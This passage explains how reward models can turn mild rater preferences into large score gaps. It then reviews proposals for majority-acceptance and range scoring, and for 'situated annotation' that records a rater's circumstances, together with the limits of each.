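A reward model can give two good answers the same score. But when raters are forced to choose between them, a mild preference can become a score gap, and strong optimisation can then make the model being trained write the slightly more popular answer almost every time. If the developer instead gave the same reward to every answer that most raters accept, the model would keep writing both.

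Chua and colleagues didn't train a model, so nobody knows how well this method would work. It would also discard information, since a barely adequate answer would score the same as an excellent one. The developer would also have to choose the threshold. The range of scores that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose keeps more of that detail, but a wide range can mean either that people are divided or that they are unsure. Neither method shows which answer suits a particular user. When only one answer is right, majority acceptance doesn't protect against errors, since most patients might accept a wrong dose.

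### Asking people in the situation of use

Even in a well-designed rating project, developers have to imagine the people who will use the chatbot. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) propose "situated annotation", which records a person's situation and reasons along with their judgement. Developers would collect these annotations from paid raters before release and from users afterwards.

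In their example, a rater compares two replies to a request for advice about stress. One offers practical strategies and the other sympathy. The rater is under acute stress and chooses sympathy. Standard training would treat this as a general preference for sympathy, and users who wanted practical help could get less of it. A note about the rater's state and reasons would help the developer interpret the choice.

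The example also shows that an influence that distorts one person's feedback can be useful information in another's. A paid rater's stress is little evidence of what other people need, so a developer should keep it from affecting the rater's answers. But a stressed user's wish for sympathy is a good reason to give that user a sympathetic reply. Situated annotation could add most in cases like the user's, because it can capture needs that never appear in the prompt.

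Arzberger and colleagues present research directions rather than a tested method, and they describe several obstacles. A situation has almost unlimited details, from mood to religion, so someone has to choose which to record. People also find it hard to put their values into words. Interviews can help, but they are slow and their results are hard to use in training. The usual quality checks assume one correct label, which situated judgements may not have.

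Rating in the situation of use also does not solve the problems of the task. Users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down still have to work out what they are being asked to judge. Users who describe their health or distress give up more privacy than users who only choose between two answers. The woman with the sore knee can say immediately whether the advice was clear, but she may not find out for months whether it was good for her kidneys.
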